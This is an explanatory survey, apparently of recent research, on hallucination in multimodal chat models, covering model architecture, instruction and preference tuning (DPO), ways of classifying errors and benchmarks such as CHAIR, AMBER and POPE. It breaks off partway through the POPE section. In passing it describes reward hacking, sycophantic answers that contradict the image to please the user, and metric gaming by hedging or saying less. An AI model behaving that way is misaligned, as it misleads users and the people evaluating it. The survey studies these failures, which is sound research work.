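# Hallucination and poor-quality answers in multimodal chat models, and whether preference tuning reduces them

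## How a multimodal chat model is trained, and what preference tuning changes

A multimodal chat model is a language model that takes images, video or audio along with text and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about recordings. Their best-known fault is hallucination, which means stating something that the supplied image, video or audio does not support, such as mentioning an oven in a kitchen that has none. Developers try to correct this with preference tuning, a late stage of training in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. They also use it against answers that are too short, miss the question or ignore the requested format. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, calls preference tuning the standard way to reduce false objects in image descriptions.

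### Encoder, connector and language model

Most of these models have three parts, a design that *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) describes as dominant. The first is an encoder, a network already trained on images or sound, which turns the input into a list of numerical vectors. The image encoder is often CLIP or SigLIP, which were trained to match pictures with captions; the audio encoder may be Whisper, a speech recogniser. The second part is a connector, which converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words and can be as small as a single matrix. The third is the language model, which takes the converted vectors and the user's question and writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

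LLaVA, an open model from 2023, is the simplest well-known case. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used CLIP as the encoder g, so that an image X becomes a set of features Z = g(X). A trainable matrix W then gives H = WZ, a sequence of "visual tokens" of the same dimension as the word vectors. The probability of an answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

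p(y | image, question) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | image, question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each new token thus depends on the image, the question and the answer so far. The formula doesn't fix how much each of these counts, so a continuation can be very probable because it usually follows the preceding words, regardless of what the image shows.

An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, call the LLaVA design late fusion. The language model's errors are not used to adjust the encoder, which makes training simple but limits how well the two parts can work together. Many recent models, including Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5, use what An and colleagues call mid-fusion. They keep an encoder but feed its output into a backbone trained on several kinds of input at once. Early fusion drops the separate encoder and maps text, pictures and sound into one shared space from the start.

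### The order of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the encoder learns from images or recordings, the language model learns to predict the next token in very large amounts of text, and a further round of training joins the two. Liu and colleagues kept that round short for LLaVA, freezing the encoder and the language model and training only the matrix W on 595,000 captioned pictures. Newer systems use far more data in this round. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports using 26 trillion tokens of text for the Flash version, then 22 trillion tokens of mixed data to train the language model, image encoder and audio encoder together. The general stage in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) used about 4 trillion tokens, nearly half of them audio.

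Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, turns the pretrained system into one that answers requests. Each example consists of an input, an instruction and a target answer, and training lowers the loss

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | image, instruction, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the target answer. The model learns to imitate. For LLaVA this stage used 158,000 examples and changed the connector and the language model, while the encoder stayed frozen.

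Preference tuning follows because an imitation objective cannot fully measure whether an answer is preferred or faithful to the evidence, according to *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Recipes differ between developers. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists supervised fine-tuning, then training on text-only data to transfer abilities from a stronger teacher model, then reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, on tasks such as mathematics and reading text in images. Some developers combine learned preferences with rewards from automatic checkers.

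### Why instruction tuning can teach hallucination

The instruction-tuning loss compares the model's output with a target answer, but checks neither against the picture. If the target contains a statement the picture does not support, training still makes the model more likely to produce it.

LLaVA's targets carried this risk because a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote them. Liu and colleagues gave it human-written captions for each picture, along with the names and coordinates of objects in the picture, and asked for conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions in the tone of someone looking at the image. In one published example, several people stand around a car in an underground garage. GPT-4's description puts one person on the left, one in the middle and one on the right, which the coordinates could support. It also says that all three are working together to pack the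 car, which is a reasonable guess, but the captions don't specify what each person is doing. Other targets were plainly wrong. *To See is to Believe* (2023) reproduces several of these and replaces the text-only model with GPT-4V, which takes the image as input.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, identify two other sources of similar mismatches. Captions collected from the web for pretraining often describe things that are not in the picture. Random cropping, a common way to vary training images, can cut out an object that the caption still names.

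It is harder to establish how much of the problem comes from bad targets. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked several models for short captions of photographs from COCO, a large labelled image collection that also supplied the pictures for LLaVA's instruction data. LLaVA named at least one absent object in 32.7% of its captions, compared with 13.0% for OSCAR, an older and smaller captioning model, and 3.7% for InstructBLIP, which learned from a wide range of public datasets with shorter answers. Li and colleagues suspect that LLaVA's machine-written instructions are to blame. But LLaVA's captions averaged 64 words and InstructBLIP's between 8 and 9, and a longer caption has more room for mistakes, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the difference comes from the origin of the data or the length of the answers.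 They also found that, across four models, roughly half of the invented objects were among the ten most frequent objects in COCO, which fits their suspicion better.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, used an automatic scorer to discard 30, 50 or 70% of LLaVA's training examples, then retrained the model. Scores on two hallucination tests hardly changed. The researchers acknowledge that the scorer may have been too weak to find the bad examples, but the result could also mean that hallucination has causes other than false answers in the training data.

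One such cause is a target answer that is true but too detailed. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, which introduced LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that raising the input resolution to 448 by 448 pixels markedly reduced hallucination in detailed descriptions. They suggest that a few errors in the training data do limited harm, but that when many targets mention details too fine for the encoder to resolve, the model can lower its loss only by guessing. They give no figure for the reduction in descriptions, and the higher resolution added half a point or less on POPE, a test of yes/no questions about objects. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that the people who write target answers cannot know what the model is able to make out in an image, so their answers train it to speculate.

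Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, tested this idea directly. They started from photographs with long human-written descriptions and had a language model turn each description into questions. The model to be trained then answered every question several times. If it was wrong more than 20% of the time, they counted the detail as unknown to that model and had Google's Gemini delete it or make it vaguer, for example by changing "three limousines" to "vehicles". Human annotators found 33.4% of the statements in LLaVA-7B's captions to be wrong when it was tuned on the original descriptions, and 17.1% when it was tuned on the adapted ones.

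Along with that gain, the captions shrank from 109 words to 55, and their coverage of the reference details fell from 48.1% to 31.8%. Brevity does not explain the whole effect, since simply cutting sentences from the training descriptions gave a worse balance of accuracy and detail on the automatic measures. The human check covered only 20 images per model, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the two other small models in the study changed in the same direction.

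Models can also answer with what is usual even when the picture clearly shows something else. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images, each with one normal image and one altered to show an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen recent models counted correctly on 91.6% of the normal images and 49.5% of the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% on the normal images and 97.5% on the altered ones. Of the models' wrong answers on altered images, 77% were the usual number for that subject.

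The models seem to give the standard answer because they recognise the subject in the picture, not because of how the question is worded. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, whereas blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. An explicit warning that images might be altered raised average accuracy only to 53.8%. The pictures are deliberately odd, so the error rate is a poor guide to how often models go wrong on ordinary ones. Instruction tuning cannot be the only cause, because the sixteen models include Qwen3-VL models, which were later trained with reinforcement learning and still often gave the standard answer.

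### Preference pairs and reward models

Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate example answers without showing it which answers to avoid. Yu and colleagues trace hallucination to this lack of negative feedback, which makes it hard for a model to learn when its description goes beyond what the image supports. The instruction-tuning loss can also penalize a model as much for using a synonym of the reference word as for getting a fact wrong.

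A preference pair adds the missing contrast. It consists of an input x, here an image with a prompt, and two answers, one marked "chosen" (y⁺) and the other "rejected" (y⁻). The two answers might describe the same kitchen in nearly the same words, except that the rejected one mentions an oven that isn't in the image. People can label the answers, as in the early projects LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V, or another model can. Researchers can also create the rejected answer by inserting an error into a good one. The model also learns from other differences between the chosen and rejected answers, so if the chosen ones are usually shorter, it learns to give shorter answers.

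To learn from such pairs, most methods assume that every answer has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = exp r(x, y⁺) / (exp r(x, y⁺) + exp r(x, y⁻)) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The model is a simplification because an annotator may prefer one answer for its accuracy and another for its detail, and the score combines both judgements into a single number.

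The older route to preference tuning has two steps. Developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to estimate r by minimising

L = − E log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where E stands for the average over all pairs. They then let the chat model write answers and adjust it by reinforcement learning so as to maximise

E r(x, y) − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x))

E averages over inputs x and over answers y generated by π, the model being trained, and π(y | x) is the probability π gives to answer y for input x. The reference model π₀ is normally a frozen copy of the base model (the instruction-tuned model before preference tuning). KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over answers generated by π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The constant β sets the weight of the KL term.

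The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on. When π is pushed beyond such answers, it produces ones that score well without being better, which is called reward hacking. With images, the reward model has another weakness. It usually starts as a copy of the instruction-tuned model, and Sun and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to detect the hallucinations it was supposed to mark down.

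### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. For any reward r, the model that maximises the penalised objective above has a known form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is far too large to compute. Solving the equation for the reward gives

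r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input, and in that difference the term with Z(x) cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

L = − E log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) )

The symbols are the same as before. Each logarithm measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since preference tuning began, and the expression inside σ is the margin by which the chosen answer has gained on the rejected one. Training needs only the probabilities that π and π₀ assign to two fixed answers, so it does not need a reward model or require π to generate any text. Pairs whose margin is still negative have the largest influence on each update.

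For one pair with β = 0.1, the margin is zero at the start of training because π equals π₀, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 relative to the reference model and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss falls to about 0.47. If both log-probabilities instead fall relative to the reference model, the chosen answer's by 2 and the rejected answer's by 7, the margin is 0.1 × (−2 − (−7)), which is again 0.5, so the loss is the same.

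| State of the model | Change in log-probability, chosen | Change in log-probability, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Both fall | −2 | −7 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

The loss is the same for the last two rows, although they describe very different models. In the second-to-last row, the good answer has become about seven times as probable as before. In the last row, it has dropped to about a seventh of its former probability, and the bad answer to less than a thousandth. The probability lost by both answers must go to answers outside the pair, and this pair does not constrain which ones. They may be better descriptions, vaguer ones, or ones with new mistakes.

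A falling DPO loss therefore shows only that the model separates the two answers more sharply than before. The model may not have become more likely to write the good answer, and it may be telling the two apart by their wording alone, without using the image. Some later methods add training terms that involve the image for this reason. Finding out whether the tuned model hallucinates less requires checking the answers it writes.

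### LLaVA-1.5-7B as the common test base

Much of the published evidence on these methods comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from late 2023. It uses a connector of two small layers to join a CLIP encoder for images of 336 by 336 pixels to Vicuna v1.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The joining stage used 558,000 image-text pairs, and instruction tuning used 665,000 examples. GPT-4 had written 158,000 of these examples for the first LLaVA, another 40,000 were text-only conversations, and the rest came from existing datasets for question answering, reading text in images, captioning and locating objects. Many of the examples from existing datasets included explicit format instructions such as "Answer the question using a single word or phrase."

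LLaVA-1.5's training data are public, and even the larger version, with 13 billion parameters, trains in about a day on eight A100 graphics processors. Research groups that tune the same model can also compare their gains directly. Researchers still start from LLaVA models. The four public preference-tuned models that Lee compared in November 2026 (RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO) all start from LLaVA-1.5-7B, and *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (August 2026) works on the same family.

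Gains on LLaVA-1.5 may not carry over to current models. Some of its hallucinations probably come from low resolution and a frozen encoder, and a newer model may lack those errors or make different ones. LLaVA-1.5 was also trained jointly on far less image and text data than MiMo-V2.6 or Qwen3.5-Omni, which used trillions of tokens. Its language model, Vicuna, had only been through instruction tuning, so an experiment on LLaVA-1.5 measures the effect of a first round of preference tuning. A model such as Qwen3-VL has already had reinforcement learning before release, so the easiest improvements may already have been made. LLaVA-1.5 also cannot process sound or several images at once, so questions about audio and video have to be studied on other models.

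## Deciding what counts as a hallucination

Before checking whether a tuned model hallucinates less, we have to decide which of its statements are errors. The working definition of a hallucination is a statement that the supplied image, video or audio does not support. This settles most cases, but a long answer usually mixes true statements, false ones and guesses that nobody could check. A single verdict on the whole answer leaves out most of what went wrong, so annotators often mark each claim separately.

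### Marking an answer claim by claim

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniHallu*, applied this method to 10,000 samples covering images, video and sound. For one image description it comes down to four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. Each should state one fact, make sense on its own and add nothing that the answer leaves out.
2. Compare each claim with the picture, ignoring what is usually true of such scenes.
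3. Label the claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to check from the picture.
4. Note the type of each error, and count the three labels separately.

*Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) uses the same three labels under the names entailment, contradiction and neutral.

Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a green raincoat standing to the left of a bicycle, outside a bakery with two loaves in its window. The rest of the pavement around her is visible and empty. A model writes: "A woman in a green raincoat is standing to the right of a bicycle, with a dog beside her. There are three loaves in the bakery window. She is waiting for a friend."

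| Claim | What the picture shows | Label | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman is wearing a green raincoat | The same | Supported | None |
| She is standing to the right of a bicycle | She is to its left | Contradicted | Position |
| A dog is beside her | No dog | Contradicted | Object |
| There are three loaves in the window | Two loaves | Contradicted | Number |
| She is waiting for a friend | Nothing about why she is there | Impossible to check | Unsupported guess |

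Yang and colleagues treat an answer as hallucinated if it contains even one bad claim, so this answer counts as hallucinated. The picture contradicts 60% of the answer's claims and fails to support 80% of them.

These percentages also depend on how we split the text into claims. If the model had invented "a small brown dog beside her", a marker could count one false claim or four (there is a dog, it is small, it is brown, it is beside her). *Atomic Visual Entailment* requires using no more claims than needed and keeps the subject, verb and place together when they describe one event. *IntroConformal* (2026) requires exactly one fact per claim, which tends to produce more claims and so more errors for the same invented dog.

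Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to split each description into claims, with an average of 4.2 for an image, 5.6 for a video and 3.5 for a sound recording. Three trained annotators then reviewed every sample. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.89 for images, 0.86 for video and 0.83 for audio. The researchers still discarded about 24% of the samples because the annotators disagreed, so the final collection probably contains fewer borderline cases than ordinary answers do.

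### Types of error in answers about images

The best-known breakdown of hallucinations comes from RLHF-V. Yu and colleagues collected answers from Muffin, an open model from 2023, to about 1,400 prompts and asked people to correct the wrong parts. On average, an answer had 64 words and needed 2.65 corrections. The table's examples of miscounting and misread text come from *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

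| Type | Example | Share of corrections in RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A dog that is not in the picture | 41.2% |
| Position or relation | A cup "on" the table that is under it | 20.3% |
| Number | Five cygnets where there are six | 16.5% |
| Attribute | A round clock described as square | 10.0% |
| Action | A walking person described as running | 5.3% |
| Misread text | Bus number 727 read as 720 | No separate figure |
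| Miscellaneous | | 6.8% |

A test that checks only for invented objects would miss almost 59% of these corrections. The share for actions depends partly on how often Muffin's answers mentioned actions, so a low share doesn't mean that Muffin was good at recognising them.

The mix of errors also changes with the questions. Yu and colleagues had people mark Muffin's answers to 146 other prompts, many of them short questions, including some about counting. Of those answers, 26.0% contained a number error and 16.4% a position error, whereas position errors are more common than number errors in the table.

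Researchers also draw the boundaries between types differently. RLHF-V classifies a miscounted group of birds as a number error. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) treats quantities and actions as attributes. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) places the number and location of objects at the object level and the relations between objects at the scene level. A fall in "attribute hallucination" can therefore refer to different errors in different papers.

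### False premises, misleading text and missing images

Some errors start with a question that assumes something false. Sun and colleagues showed models a parked motorcycle with no rider and asked for the gender of the person riding it. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version trained with additional instruction data answered that it was a man. An annotator can mark such an answer by writing out the assumption as a separate claim ("someone is riding the motorcycle") and labeling it contradicted.

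The answer from their preference-tuned model, LLaVA-RLHF, is harder to classify. It declined to guess the rider's gender and mentioned that the motorcycle was parked, but then discussed what gender the rider might be, without correcting the false assumption that there was a rider. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, give credit only when an answer rejects the false assumption. That seems the better rule, since a user could read LLaVA-RLHF's answer and still believe there was a rider.

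False-premise questions need their own category because a model can correctly say an object is absent when asked directly, yet go along with a question that presupposes it. Khayatan and colleagues asked about objects that would fit a scene but were absent, such as a baseball cap at a baseball game. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered no 81.5% of the time when asked whether the object was there. It rejected the false premise only 64.8% of the time when the question presupposed the object, for example by asking about the logo on the cap. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 54.6% and 6.3%.

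Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, found a similar drop when questions asked about a look-alike of the pictured object, such as a magazine when the picture shows a newspaper. Switching on step-by-step reasoning lowered the average accuracy of five models on these false-premise questions from 60.9% to 40.2%.

A prompt can also contradict the picture. *PENDULUM* (2025) uses the term multimodal sycophancy for answers that go against the visual evidence to agree with the user's stated belief. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, extend the idea to captions, retrieved passages and other text that comes with an image. They tested GPT-5.1 on 499 pictures of odd scenes, with and without a false sentence describing what one would normally expect. Its accuracy was 26.3% with the picture alone and 7.9% with the false sentence added. The wording of the sentence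 matters a great deal, though. When GPT-4o rewrote the false sentences for 100 of the pictures, accuracy on those was 68.0%.

Since the text is also part of the input, the marker needs a rule for when it conflicts with the picture. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) argues that every evaluation should state in advance which source takes precedence. If the user asks what the picture shows, the picture should take precedence, so a false claim is still a hallucination even if the user suggested it. If the user asks for a summary of the caption, the caption should take precedence.

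The most extreme case is a confident answer about an image the user never supplied, perhaps because an upload failed. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from hallucination. It defines hallucination as adding false details to a real input, and a mirage as inventing the input itself and basing the rest of the conversation on it. Under the claim-by-claim procedure, every visual claim in such an answer is unsupported. It still makes sense to count these answers separately, because the model needs to notice that the image is missing, and describing real images better would not help.

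Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, include blank and wrong images. They count an answer as a mirage unless it acknowledges that the image is blank or wrong or, for a wrong image, describes what it shows. Wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray, are also hard for people to judge. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 for blank images. Accuracy alone would not reveal mirages, since a model can often guess the right answer from the wording of the question.

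### Errors about video and sound

When the input is video, a model can also be wrong about what happens over time. *Distorted or Fabricated?*, a survey by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes events that the model got wrong from events that it made up. A model makes up an event if it reports that a watermelon burst after a shot when the melon stayed whole. It gets the order wrong if it says that someone sat down and then stood up when they did the reverse, and the duration wrong if it says that ten seconds of stirring lasted a minute. Models also miscount repeated actions and merge people from different scenes into one person. *Learning to Decode Against Compositional Hallucination in Video Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adds a category for errors about the camera, which would cover an answer that mistakes a zoom for a person walking closer.

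The simplest audio error is to report a sound that is not in the recording, such as birdsong in a clip that contains only traffic. A model can also infer a sound from the picture, such as sizzling when a frying pan is visible but the soundtrack is silent. *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding* (2026), which tests models on first-person video, identifies this as one of two main failures, along with poor grounding of background sounds.

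Background noise can also lead a model to report an action that the video does not show. Huang and colleagues judge claims by the visual evidence, so a dog that barks off screen could count as invented. For models that also receive the soundtrack, it is fairer to accept a claim if either the picture or the sound supports it, but to reject "a dog is visible" when the dog is only heard.

### Inferences, hedges, added knowledge and omissions

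Most people would accept "it has been raining" as a description of a street with puddles and wet umbrellas, but a guess from habit can look just as reasonable. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), models shown objects with an essential part removed often report that the part is visible. "The aeroplane has engines" would be a safe inference if the wings were out of view, but it is wrong if the picture shows the wings without engines. A workable rule is to accept an inference when visible evidence makes the alternatives unlikely, and otherwise to label it impossible to check.

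In one example, Sun and colleagues asked where a photograph was taken. Their reference answer was an airport in Houston, based on a sign welcoming people to the city. LLaVA-RLHF named George Bush Intercontinental Airport, which Sun and colleagues present as the more helpful answer. But Houston has another large passenger airport, so the name is a guess unless something else in the picture identifies the building.

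Published rules disagree on how to treat hedged guesses. *IntroConformal* removes words such as "possibly" and "appears to" before checking, so "there appears to be a dog beside her" becomes a plain false claim. Liu, Gangal and colleagues want to keep the hedge, because "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and they would count a hedged claim only if it is precise enough to prove wrong. The choice matters for preference tuning because a model that learned only to add "appears to" would improve under the second rule but not the first. Counting hedged errors separately would reveal that change.

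A model may also add world knowledge that the picture cannot confirm. For example, it may correctly say that the Eiffel Tower in a photograph opened in 1889. Chen and colleagues would not count this as a hallucination, because their definition covers only conflicts with the input or with established knowledge. Under the strict definition, the date is unsupported. It seems best to label such claims as impossible to check from the picture, then check them against a reference work and report any mistakes as factual errors.

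Asadi and colleagues mention missing details alongside added ones when they describe hallucination, but the claim-by-claim procedure checks only what the answer says. It can't detect omissions, so a model that wrote almost nothing would score very well. Omissions lower coverage instead, which is the share of what is in the input that the answer mentions. An omission counts as a hallucination only when the answer claims to be complete. For example, "The only thing on the table is a cup" is false if there is also a plate.

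### Factual recall, and where the definitions disagree

If a chat model says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, when Jon Fosse did, it has made an error of factual recall. The question includes no image or sound, so better use of visual or audio input could not have prevented the error. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls this a factuality hallucination and separates it from a faithfulness hallucination, in which the answer departs from what the user supplied.

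An answer can be true in general but wrong about the image, such as "Rabbits have two ears" for a picture altered to show a rabbit with four. Other errors could count as failures of either factuality or faithfulness to the image. Chen and colleagues describe a model that mistakes the Louvre in a photograph for the Egyptian pyramids. They classify this as a factuality error, although a careful look at the picture would also have ruled it out.

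The word "extrinsic" is also confusing because papers define it differently. Liu, Gangal and colleagues explain that it usually describes a statement that may be true but that the source neither supports nor contradicts. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) instead uses it for information with no basis in the model's training data.

Definitions of hallucination differ most over claims that nobody can check. The table applies four definitions to the last claim about the woman outside the bakery.

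| Source | What makes a claim a hallucination | Does "she is waiting for a friend" count? |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The input contradicts it or does not support it | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | It conflicts with the input or with world knowledge | No |
| Huang and colleagues (video) | It contradicts what the video shows | No, by the main definition |
| Liu, Gangal and colleagues | It is false in the reference world that the evaluator chose | No, its truth is unknown |

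Huang and colleagues are not entirely consistent, because their category of fabricated content also includes claims that merely lack visual evidence. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of text-only models, defines hallucination more broadly than any of the four. It counts some correct statements as hallucinations if nothing in the training data supports them.

The choice of definition can determine whether a model seems to have improved. Suppose tuning removes the sentence about the friend and leaves the other four claims unchanged. The error rate falls from 80% to 75% if every unsupported claim counts as a hallucination, but rises from 60% to 75% if only contradicted claims count, even though the new answer contains no new mistakes.

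## Measuring hallucination in answers about images

Most papers on preference tuning report results on the same few tests. The table lists the main ones. Each test has its own definition of an error, and none uses the full claim-by-claim procedure. Several use images or labels from the COCO photograph collection.

| Test | Material | Errors counted | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | Descriptions of COCO photographs, often 500 | Absent objects, from 80 types | COCO labels and human captions |
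| Object HalBench | Descriptions of 300 COCO photographs | Absent objects, from 80 types | COCO labels, after ChatGPT lists the objects |
| AMBER | 1,004 images, 14,216 yes/no questions | Absent objects, from 337 types; wrong yes/no answers | Labels made for the test |
| POPE | 500 COCO photographs, 9,000 yes/no questions | Wrong answers about whether an object is present | COCO labels |
| MMHal-Bench | 96 images, one question each | Answers with any hallucination | GPT-4, without the image |
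| MHumanEval | 146 images with prompts | Answers with any hallucination, by type | Human annotators |

### CHAIR

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) because the usual caption scores, which compare a caption with human-written ones, did not reliably penalize invented objects. Training one captioning model to raise such a score increased it from 107.6 to 117.2, but also increased the share of captions mentioning an object absent from the image from 8.4% to 13.6%.

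CHAIR comes in two forms:

CHAIRi = mentions of absent objects / all object mentions

CHAIRs = captions with at least one absent object / all captions

The letters in CHAIRi and CHAIRs stand for "instance" and "sentence". Captions in 2018 were usually one sentence long, but papers now apply CHAIRs to whole descriptions. A script finds words that match one of COCO's 80 object types, using a list of synonyms that turns "player" into "person", for example. Another rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object is present if COCO's labels include it or if a human caption of the same photograph mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both sources, because COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call "tables", and human captions omit many objects that the labels include.

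Suppose an image contains five objects: a person, a dog, a bench, a bicycle and an umbrella. Caption A names the person, the dog, the bench and a backpack that isn't there. Caption B names only the person and the dog. Caption C is the same as A but mentions the dog four more times.

| Caption | Wrong mentions / all mentions | CHAIRi | Wrong objects / distinct objects | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
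| A | 1 / 4 | 25% | 25% | 3/5 (60%) |
| B | 0 / 2 | 0% | 0% | 2/5 (40%) |
| C | 1 / 8 | 12.5% | 25% | 3/5 (60%) |

Caption B has the lowest error rate but gives the least information. Neither CHAIR formula includes recall, so CHAIR alone cannot show whether a model has become more accurate or just names fewer objects. Caption C halves its CHAIRi without correcting any errors. Lee found that 57 to 65% of object mentions by LLaVA-1.5-7B and four tuned versions repeated an object type already named in the description. The untuned model had a CHAIRi of 14.4%, but 26.4% of the distinct objects it named were wrong, presumably because it repeated real objects more often than hallucinated ones.

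The wording of the prompt also affects CHAIR scores. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its average caption length rose from 64 to 91 words, CHAIRi from 10.5% to 18.8%, and CHAIRs from 32.7% to 62.7%. The change in prompt also reversed the order of two models on CHAIRi. A CHAIR score from another paper is therefore a poor baseline unless the prompt and the length limit were the same.

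CHAIR also checks only for object types in COCO, which don't include lamps, so it would miss an invented lamp. In the earlier example of the woman outside the bakery, CHAIR would catch the invented dog but not the bicycle's wrong position or the wrong number of loaves.

### Object HalBench and AMBER

Object HalBench is a version of CHAIR for long descriptions. Yu and colleagues used 300 COCO photographs and eight differently worded requests for a detailed description, so that the result would depend less on any one wording. They replaced CHAIR's word-matching script with ChatGPT, which lists the objects each answer mentions, because they found that it missed fewer objects and made fewer false matches. COCO's labels still determine which objects are wrong. The mention-level rate corresponds to CHAIRi and the response-level rate to CHAIRs, except that the response-level rate leaves out answers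 that name no COCO object, such as "a lovely, peaceful scene" in reply to a difficult picture.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, changed the images and the labels. They worried that models had trained on the well-known labelled collections, so they took pictures from a part of COCO without public labels and from a free photograph site. Annotators then labelled everything visible, including backgrounds such as floors, which produced a vocabulary of 337 objects. They also listed objects that were absent but that a model might well imagine. If R is the list of vocabulary objects that an answer names, A the objects in the image and H the list of tempting absent objects, then for each answer:

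CHAIR = 1 − |R ∩ A| / |R|

Cover = |R ∩ A| / |A|

Cog = |R ∩ H| / |R|

Hal = 1 if CHAIR is above zero, otherwise 0

The bars mean the number of items in a list, and ∩ means the items that two lists share. Caption A above has a CHAIR of 25%, a Cover of 60% and a Hal of 1. AMBER averages each measure over all answers, whereas Object HalBench pools all mentions before dividing. For captions A and B together, averaging gives an error rate of 12.5% and pooling gives 1/6, or about 17%.

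Hal depends heavily on how much a model writes. In the original results, GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than Qwen-VL (4.6% against 5.5%) but a higher Hal (30.7% against 23.6%). GPT-4V also covered more of the objects (67.1% against 49.4%), which gave it more chances to make at least one mistake. When Wang and colleagues cut answers off at different lengths, Hal and Cover both rose with length.

AMBER also asks yes/no questions about objects, attributes and whether two objects touch. The object is absent in all 4,924 questions about objects, so a model that always answered no would get every one right. The questions about attributes and relations only partly make up for this. The combined AMBER Score averages 1 − CHAIR with the F1 score on the yes/no questions but leaves out Cover, so a model can raise its score by describing less.

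Some of AMBER's errors come from the software that picks out nouns. It can mistake the colour orange for the fruit, or count the "water" in "water bottle" as a separate object. Like CHAIR, AMBER evaluates only the objects in free descriptions.

Scores from these tests cannot be compared with each other, even though all the tests are meant to measure wrong objects. LLaVA-1.5-7B has a CHAIR of 7.8% on AMBER and a CHAIRi of 14.4% in Lee's test on COCO, while the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B has a mention-level rate of 22.6% on Object HalBench. The larger model is unlikely to be three times worse. The tests use different prompts, vocabularies and methods of finding objects, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another model's score on the same test.

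### POPE

POPE avoids the problem of finding objects in free text by asking about them directly. Li and colleagues chose 500 COCO photographs and wrote six questions for each, all of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three ask about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. They chose the absent objects in three ways, which gives three splits of 3,000 questions:

- Random: any object type that is not in the photograph.
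- Popular: the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole collection.
- Adversarial: the absent objects that most often appear together with the ones in the photograph, such as a keyboard when there is a mouse.

The questions about present objects are the same in all three splits. Some papers use a larger version of the benchmark. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes one that adds images from two other collections, bringing the total to 27,000 questions.

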